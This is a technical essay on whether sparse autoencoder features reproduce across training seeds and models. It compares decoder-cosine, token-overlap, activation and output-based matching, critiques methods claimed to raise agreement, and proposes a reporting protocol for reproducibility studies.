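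Direction and effect identify nearly the same features as the most reproducible. Li ranked features by their lowest decoder or encoder cosine with any of their four matches. He then took as many features from the top of this ranking as had passed the output test in all four other runs. The two sets differed by at most three features in any SAE. A researcher who only wants the most reliable features could therefore rank them by cosine and run the output test on the top ones. The evidence comes from two vision models, and nobody has yet repeated the comparison on a language model.

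### Do individual features persist at all?

Paulo and Belrose describe an SAE's features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" rather than a full list of the features the model uses. Some researchers hope to list every feature in a model and use the list to check, for instance, that the model will never lie. That requires SAEs to find a single correct decomposition, in which case SAEs trained with different seeds should learn the same features.

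Unmatched features can still be meaningful. One of them responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A language model given only this description could tell with 86.5% accuracy which texts activate the feature, but the feature's alignment with its partner in the other run was just 0.10. A single run can therefore miss features that are easy to describe.

Leask and colleagues also deny that features are basic units, but for reasons that don't depend on the seed. Besides the splitting in larger dictionaries described earlier, they found that a second SAE can break features into more specific parts, as Paulo and Belrose recount. Leask and colleagues' own GPT-2 dictionaries still agreed closely between seeds. So even a feature that appears in every run may be only one of several reasonable ways to divide up a concept.

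Song and colleagues reply that a practical decomposition is more useful when its parts are stable, and that their TopK results show how stable it can be. The argument from disagreement also has a gap, since runs can disagree either because training fails to find the correct decomposition or because it finds it and adds different duplicates in each run. Song and colleagues observed the second in SAEs with spare features trained on artificial data.

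Gerasimov and colleagues take a middle position. About half of their features reappear individually in nearly every run, and they argue only for the unstable ones that runs share a subspace instead of the features themselves. To compare how much the two groups matter, they deleted four unstable features from the reconstruction for every stable one. Unstable features fire less often, but based on average firing rates, this removed about 1.6 times as many activations from the unstable group. Deleting the stable features still did far more damage to both the reconstruction and the model's predictions.

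In another experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several runs and built a new dictionary from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE. This is good evidence that many individual features persist across runs, at least if features with similar directions count as the same. But the further training made some features less reproducible, so directions that vary between runs may also help reconstruction.

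The claim about subspaces is much weaker than a claim about features. It can explain why two runs reconstruct the activations about equally well, but it does not justify reusing one run's feature names, or edits that use those features, in the other run.

### Why matches don't add up to an identity

If A is the same thing as B, and B is the same thing as C, then A is the same thing as C. Similarity above a threshold doesn't work this way. If A and B have a cosine of c, and so do B and C, then the cosine of A and C can be as low as

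c² − (1 − c²) = 2c² − 1

The cosine between A and C is lowest when they deviate from B in opposite directions. If their deviations are unrelated, it will be about c².

| Cosine of A–B and B–C | Lowest possible cosine of A–C | Cosine of A–C if deviations are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | −0.02 | 0.49 |
| 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

To guarantee a cosine of 0.7 between A and C, both would need a cosine of at least 0.92 with B.

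The other measures have the same problem. The token list {" cat", " dog", " car", " bus"} has an overlap of 0.5 with {" cat", " dog"} and with {" car", " bus"}, but those two lists share no tokens. For the output test, suppose removing A, B and C changes the output by 1, 1.5 and 2.25 units, all in the same direction. B passes as a substitute for A, and C passes as a substitute for B, each with an error of 0.25. But C fails as a substitute for A, with an error of 1.56.

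This matters when researchers follow a feature across many seeds. In Gerasimov and colleagues' 96 runs, an anchor feature matched in every other run has 95 partners, but nobody has checked whether those partners resemble one another.

We can work out how different the partners could be. Suppose there are N of them, all with directions of length one and a cosine of at least 0.7 with the anchor. The sum of their directions extends at least 0.7N along the anchor, so its squared length is at least 0.49N². That squared length is also N plus the cosines of all N(N − 1) ordered pairs of different partners. The average cosine between partners is therefore at least

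(0.49N − 1) / (N − 1)

This gives −0.02 for two partners, as before, and 0.48 for 95. The partners of a feature that reappears in every run can't be unrelated on average, but every pair could still have a cosine below 0.7. If the threshold were 0.9, their average cosine would be at least 0.81.

A high reappearance rate supports the claim that nearly every run has a direction close to the anchor's. To claim that the runs all learned one feature, researchers would also have to compare those directions with one another and report how many pairs match.

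Counts of distinct features have a related weakness, because they depend partly on the order in which the features are considered. Gerasimov and colleagues build their pool by removing duplicates one at a time, using the same threshold of 0.7. Suppose A and C both match B but not each other. If B enters the pool first, A and C both count as duplicates and one feature remains. If A enters first, B is a duplicate but C isn't, so two remain.

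### Directions need shared coordinates

All these comparisons of direction require both SAEs to use activations from the same layer of the same trained model. Separately trained models don't share a set of axes, so a cosine between their features has no clear meaning.

*Features of SAEs are universal* (2026), a LessWrong post, tested this with nine copies of Pythia-70M trained from different seeds. Its author applied an SAE trained on one copy to the activations of the others. The average explained variance ranged from 0.75 to −2.11, depending on the layer. It was negative from the second block onward, meaning that the SAE did worse than always predicting the mean activation. The author then fitted a rotation that brought one model's activations as close as possible to the other's on the same text. With this rotation, the same SAE's explained variance was between 0.85 and 0.99.

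The matched decoder directions had average cosines of 0.91 to 0.93 before any rotation. This is surprising, because the fitted rotations looked like random ones, and unrelated directions in 512 dimensions would have a best cosine of only about 0.2. The SAEs may have started from the same random weights and moved little, as Yang's did. The cosines would then reflect those shared starting weights rather than anything the two models had in common. Whatever the cause, the SAE didn't work on the other model despite the high decoder cosines.

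To compare directions across models, researchers should fit an alignment and use it to rotate one set of directions before taking cosines. A rotation in 512 dimensions has 130,816 free parameters, so they should test it on text they didn't use to fit it. Good reconstruction after the rotation doesn't prove that individual features correspond. In the same study, random noise with the right mean and covariance scored 0.94 to 0.98, so aligning the overall shape of the activations may be enough to get a high score.

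The same problem can arise within a single training run of a language model. *Features of SAEs are universal* compared an early and a final checkpoint of one Pythia-70M model at one layer. Applying the SAE from one checkpoint to the other gave an explained variance of −0.86, which rose to 0.73 after a rotation. Activation measures don't need an alignment, because they compare codes on the same text rather than directions. This is simplest when both language models split the text into the same tokens.

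### The evidence each claim needs

Token overlap alone is enough to show that two features respond most strongly to the same words in a corpus, if their top tokens overlap far more than those of unrelated features with equally common tokens. That would justify reusing a label such as "yellow" or "percent signs". A label such as "riverbanks" also depends on context, so it needs more evidence.

When a claim is about context, token overlap can only be used to screen candidates. It can narrow thousands of candidates to a few, and the researcher then compares the activations of those few at every position. The token lists should be long and the overlap threshold low, because short lists can miss a true partner that ranks the same words differently. Even then, the screen will miss some partners, so a feature that fails it may still have a counterpart.

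For edits, decoder cosine is a better first screen than token overlap. It needs no text, and a pair with a cosine below 0.87 can't pass the removal test at the edited layer. Later layers occasionally reverse that result, so the final check has to be at the output.

| Claim about two features | Evidence needed | Role of token overlap |
|---|---|---|
| "Responds to the same words" | Token overlap well above that of unrelated features with equally common tokens, for a stated corpus and list length | Enough on its own |
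| "Detects the same contexts" | High activation correlation over the same positions, on text not used to find the match | Screen only |
| "Writes the same direction" | High signed decoder cosine between SAEs with separate seeds, in shared coordinates | None |
| "Can replace the other in an edit", by removal | A low output error on new inputs; a low layer error is a good but imperfect substitute | Screen only |
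| "Can replace the other in an edit", by steering | Similar changes in output when the same amount of each direction is added; a decoder cosine of at least 0.875 is a first check | None |

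## How does disagreement change what a study can say about reproducibility?

When decoder cosine and token overlap disagree, one pair of runs can produce several reproducibility figures. In a hypothetical example, a researcher searches a second run for matches to 1,000 features from the first. Of these, 450 pass the decoder cosine threshold, 600 pass the token overlap threshold, and 380 pass both.

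| | Tokens match | Tokens don't match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction matches | 380 | 70 | 450 |
| Direction doesn't match | 220 | 330 | 550 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

The researcher could truthfully write that 38%, 45%, 60% or 67% of the features "reproduce". The lowest figure is the share of features that pass both tests, and the highest is the share that pass at least one.

The 45% and the 60% alone don't determine the rest of the table. If a share a of features passes one test and a share b passes the other, the share that passes both can be anywhere from max(0, a + b − 1) to min(a, b), which here is 5% to 45%. The measures would disagree about 95% of the features at the low end of that range and 15% at the high end. Peng and colleagues' separate totals for Gemini left a similarly wide range, from 13% to 68%.

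In the full table, 38% of features pass both tests, compared with the 27% (0.45 × 0.60) expected if the tests were unrelated, so the tests tend to agree. Of the features that match by direction, 84% also match by tokens, but only 63% of the features that match by tokens also match by direction. In these runs, a direction match would therefore be good evidence of shared top tokens, while a token match would be weaker evidence of a shared direction.

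Even the 380 can be misleading if the researcher searched for partners separately under each measure. A feature might pass the cosine test with feature 12 of the other run and the token test with feature 90. If only 300 of the 380 have the same partner under both measures, then 30% of features have a single partner that passes both tests.

### Similar performance from different features

Two SAEs can perform almost equally well even when their features don't match. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* trained four types of SAE on up to 50 million activations and compared them with SAEs of the same design trained on 500 million. On a measure of how well the model's predictions were preserved, where 1 means no loss, one ReLU SAE on Gemma-2-2B scored 0.993 after 5 million activations and 0.995 after 500 million.

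The features themselves differed much more. The next table compares smaller-budget SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with their 500-million-activation references. "Same partner" means that the encoder and decoder matchings pair a feature with the same feature in the reference SAE. "Shared" also requires both cosines to exceed 0.7.

| SAE type | Training activations | Same partner | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5 million | 76% | 28% |
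| ReLU | 25 million | 83% | 41% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85% | 47% |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80% | 17% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83% | 29% |

The same-partner figures may overstate the agreement, because the SAEs seem to share their starting weights. In two of the study's three example pairs, both features have the same index (2782 in one pair, 1507 in the other), which would be extremely unlikely with independent seeds. In one of these two pairs, the mean of the encoder and decoder cosines is below 0.2. One feature responds to the word "average" and the mathematics around it, and the other to mathematical formatting and LaTeX code. Both matchings may have paired them only because they started with the same weights.

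The study also proves that, under certain conditions, an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of the activations will eventually learn the same features as one trained on all of them. One condition is that every dictionary with the lowest possible loss contains the same features. If several different dictionaries reach that loss, more data won't determine which one a run learns. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a second run would learn the same features.

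The evidence that the SAEs perform similarly comes from eight evaluations in SAEBench, a standard test suite for SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin checked how much the suite's scores vary when the same SAE is tested again, whether they track the ground truth on synthetic SAEs, and whether they distinguish stages of training. Two of the eight evaluations, targeted probe perturbation (TPP) and spurious correlation removal (SCR), failed more than one check, and the others were noisier than researchers had assumed. Similar scores may therefore mean either that the SAEs are equally good or that the tests can't distinguish them.

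#### Attribution graphs

Analyses built on features can also depend on the run. An attribution graph estimates how changing one feature's code would change the encoder scores of features in the next layer. Researchers use these graphs to trace how a model produces its output. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* tested whether the graph from one seed could be rebuilt from the graph of another, using TopK SAEs on two adjacent layers of Pythia-70M. The rebuilt graph scores 1 if it is a perfect copy, and an empty graph scores 0.

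The score was 0.22 when each feature could have at most one partner, and 0.57 when a feature could be matched to a weighted combination of several others. Only 20% of decoder directions could be reproduced by a single feature from the other run, so a circuit described feature by feature would mostly not carry over to another seed.

The score also depended on whether the graph included inactive features. A separate comparison covered only the part of the first run's graph involving its active features. Combinations of features scored 0.85 when the second run's graph included all its features, but 0.47 with only the active ones. Most of this loss came from features just below the TopK cutoff. Restoring the tenth of inactive features closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the loss, while restoring a random tenth recovered 11%.

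The directions of these near-cutoff features help to reproduce features that are active in the first run, but their codes are zero. Whether a feature is active affects activation correlation and graphs of active features, but not decoder cosine. Two studies of the same SAEs could therefore reach different conclusions about whether a circuit reproduces, using different measures.

### Why plausible explanations can't settle the matter

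SAE features can get convincing descriptions even when the model has learned nothing, so a convincing description shared by two features does not show that both runs found something real in the model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. For each SAE, a language model described 100 features from the texts that activated them. It then used each description to judge whether marked tokens in other texts activated the feature.

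In the larger models, descriptions of features from the trained and random versions scored about equally well, but the gap was wider in the smallest models. Anthropic had also found earlier that such scores could distinguish trained from random one-layer models, so the problem doesn't affect every model.

A likely reason is that a random model still gives each token type a consistent input vector, and its random layers preserve enough of that vector for an SAE to learn a feature for that word, which is easy to describe. When Heap and colleagues, as a control, gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, the scores fell to about chance.

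The variety of tokens that activated a feature distinguished trained models from random ones better. Features in later layers of trained models responded to more varied tokens, while features in random models responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth.

This is a particular problem for token overlap. If two SAEs trained on a random model each learn a feature for " bank", their top tokens will match perfectly even though the model has learned nothing about banks. In contrast, few features were stable by direction in Gerasimov and colleagues' random GPT-2. Neither study measured token overlap between seeds, so we don't know how much of the overlap found in trained models would also appear in random ones.

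Within a trained model, explanation scores carry some information about whether a feature is stable. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main GPT-2 setting, perfect scores were about 4.5 times as common among stable features as among unstable ones. But the scores can also change for other reasons. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, training on activations chosen to be far apart, rather than at random, raised explanation scores in 79% of comparisons but generally made reconstruction worse.

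### Do methods that raise agreement improve the features?

Suppose a new training method raises the share of features that match by direction from 45% to 55% in the invented example. The reported gain would be ten percentage points regardless of which 100 features were added. If they all came from the 220 that already matched by tokens, the share that passes both tests would rise to 48%, and the share that passes at least one would stay at 67%. If they all came from the 330 that had matched by neither measure, the share that passes both would stay at 38%, and the share that passes at least one would rise to 77%.

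The next table gives the reported gains for three methods. Jedryszek and Crook add a penalty on large weights. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) requires every decoder direction to be a weighted average of real activations. Choi and colleagues' ConSDL replaces the encoder with codes optimized separately for each input.

| Method | Measure of agreement between seeds | Without the method | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
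| Weight penalty, Pythia-70M | Share of live features that pass the strict encoder and decoder test | Under 2% | About 35% |
| Archetypal SAE, DINOv2 | Average decoder cosine | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Archetypal SAE, Pythia-160M | Average decoder cosine | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| ConSDL, four models | Average decoder cosine | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| ConSDL, four models | Average activation correlation | 0.57 | 0.78 |

The archetypal results come from a replication that also tested what causes the gain. The baseline figures for ConSDL are averages over six other SAE types, calculated from the reported percentage gains.

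#### Weight penalties

The weight penalty made a larger share of features reproducible partly by removing most of the dictionary. In the sparsest setting, all 16,384 features were live without the penalty, but only 1,699 with it. The strict test therefore passed about 600 features with the penalty, compared with fewer than 330 without it. On decoder cosine alone, the share of features above 0.7 rose from just under 10% to about 50%. If that share is also of live features, the number above 0.7 fell from about 1,600 to about 850.

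Jedryszek and Crook also report that the penalty doubled the success rate of steering, from 6.3% to 13.0%. They added a feature's direction while the model wrote text, and another language model judged whether the text became more related to the feature's description. But 115 of the 300 features they sampled from the penalized SAE had no valid description, so they left those out. If we count them as failures, the success rate is 8.0%, an improvement small enough to be due to chance.

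The two researchers suspect that most of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary. They did not test this by comparing the penalized SAE with an ordinary one of about 1,700 features. The comparison matters because narrower dictionaries tend to agree more even without the penalty.

#### Shared starting points

An archetypal SAE begins with k-means, which groups similar activations and finds the centre of each group. These centres become the starting decoder directions. If two runs use the same centres, their decoders start out identical and may agree after training simply because they have not moved far.

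Brzozowski and Chung (2026) tested this in *Ablating Archetypes* by giving ordinary TopK SAEs the same starting centres without the archetypal constraint. Their average decoder cosine was 0.93 on DINOv2 and 0.89 on Pythia-160M, higher than for the archetypal SAEs. In a separate experiment on Pythia-160M, they gave each archetypal run its own random starting decoder. After 50 million tokens, the average best cosine between runs was about 0.65, compared with 0.83 for ordinary SAEs. The constraint therefore slowed the runs' convergence.

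The constraint also made reconstruction worse, reducing explained variance on Pythia-160M from 0.94 to 0.76. Gerasimov and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried archetypal SAEs on text activations, and left the method out of their comparison.

Brzozowski and Chung distinguish stability, where two runs agree at the end of training, from stabilization, where they start apart and converge. Only stabilization is evidence that the data determine the features. Researchers can check for it by plotting the distance between runs throughout training instead of reporting only the final value.

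Brzozowski and Chung also found that cosine can overstate similarity here. Activations often share a large average component, so the k-means centres all point in a somewhat similar direction. On Pythia-160M, the average cosine between different centres fell from 0.36 to 0.002 after they subtracted the mean activation. Without that step, decoder directions that stay near the mean look alike even if they have little else in common. The archetypal paper reports standardizing the activations, which would remove the mean, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the published code.

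Their tests cover images of rabbits and one layer of one language model, with a single set of training settings. The constraint may help elsewhere, but the results still show that the original comparison can't separate the effect of the constraint from that of the shared start.

Gemma Scope has the same problem, even without a special training method, because it uses only one seed. A researcher who wants to know whether one of its features would reappear has to train another SAE from a new seed.

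#### Better codes and pooled features

The evidence for ConSDL is better, because both directions and activations became more consistent from independent starting points. However, the gain over the best other method on each measure was only 1.9% for directions and 13.3% for activations. With ConSDL on CLIP, an image model, about 9,000 of 12,288 features had an average cosine above 0.7 with their partners in other runs, compared with about 4,000 for a ReLU SAE.

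The features did not become clearly more useful for classification. Choi and colleagues tested how well a few features could predict labels such as the class of an image. With one feature on Pythia-160M, ConSDL tied for the best score at 0.73. With five, it scored 0.78, while the best method scored 0.80. ConSDL also takes more computation, and the tests cover only small models.

An experiment with ConSDL shows that agreement can rise while a dictionary gets worse. ConSDL includes a penalty on similar features that are active together. On CLIP, removing this penalty raised the average decoder cosine between runs from 0.78 to 0.85, but it also raised the number of near-duplicate features from one to 5,564. On Pythia-160M, the cosine rose from 0.81 to 0.84 and the number of near-duplicates from zero to 3,191. A direction that both runs learn many times can produce many high-scoring matches,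 so researchers should report the number of distinct features alongside any agreement score.

Gerasimov and colleagues' pooled dictionary, made from the features that reappeared most often across runs, also raised agreement as measured by decoder cosine. Pools from as few as four runs consisted mainly of features that reappear often. Part of the gain in agreement comes from the selection method, because the researchers selected features by the same measure they later used to judge stability.

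Other tests give independent evidence that the pooled features are useful. The pooled dictionary scored 0.673 for predicting labels from a single feature and 0.850 for explanations, while a standard SAE scored 0.656 and 0.818. It scored slightly lower than the standard SAE on SCR and TPP, but those are the two tests Chanin advises against using. A dictionary built from the least reproducible features reconstructed activations worse than a new SAE trained on the same 2 million tokens. A stricter test of pooling would build two dictionaries from separate groups of runs and compare their activations as well as their directions.

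### A reporting protocol

A study of reproducibility could report its results in the following way.

1. Fix the claim before seeing the results. The researchers should state whether they are claiming that features share words, contexts, directions or effects. *PhysSAE* sets a good example for its main claims. Its authors wrote their predictions, thresholds and scoring rules into the analysis code, then stored a timestamped record of that code before training the networks for the final test.

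2. Choose the measure that fits the claim, and report a measure of another kind beside it. The report should give the matching rule and threshold, and for token overlap also the corpus and the length of the token lists. It should give counts as well as percentages, and say how many features are dead or duplicated.

3. Set a null for each measure, using the same search that produced the matches. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) does this for a model that predicts deaths in hospital. It selects candidate partners with similar decoder weights, then searches among them for similar behaviour over time. For the null, it runs the same search on an equal number of random candidates. Among the real matches, 77% shared at least two of three decoder variables, compared with 1.2% in the null. A high null changes the count. If 5% of unrelated features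 would pass a test and every real match passes, a result of 60% means that about 58% of features have a real match, since (0.60 − 0.05)/(1 − 0.05) = 0.58.

4. Train several runs from independent seeds, and treat pairs of runs as dependent, as *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* does. Five runs give ten pairs, but each run appears in four of them, so one unusual run affects four scores. Suppose that each pair's score is the overall mean plus a separate contribution from each of its two runs, and that these contributions have variance σ². With S runs, the variance of the average score is 4σ²/S. Treating the pairs as independent gives 4σ²/(S(S − 1)), which makes the standard error too small by a factor of √(S − 1), or 2 for five runs. Resampling whole runs instead of pairs avoids this error. The report should also say whether the starting weights, the data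 order or both varied.

5. Publish the cross-table, and say how many features have the same partner under both measures. A plot of the two scores for every feature would let readers apply other thresholds.

6. Inspect a random sample of the pairs on which the measures disagree. In the invented example, these are the 70 features that match only by direction and the 220 that match only by tokens. A sample of 50 from a large group estimates the share with a given cause to within about 14 percentage points. For direction-only matches, longer token lists and the codes at every position can show whether the features really respond to different inputs. For token-only matches, the researcher can check whether the word has different uses, whether a concept has split, or whether the cosine just misses the threshold. Reviewers should not know which group a pair comes from, and the sample should include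 some pairs on which the measures agree.

7. If the claim concerns effects, run the output test on pairs from all four cells of the table. Comparing the 380 features that match by both measures with the 70 that match only by direction would show whether token overlap helps to predict a feature's effect once the direction matches. For an overall pass rate, the researcher should weight each cell's result by the number of features in it, because a sample with equal numbers from each cell would overrepresent the smallest one.
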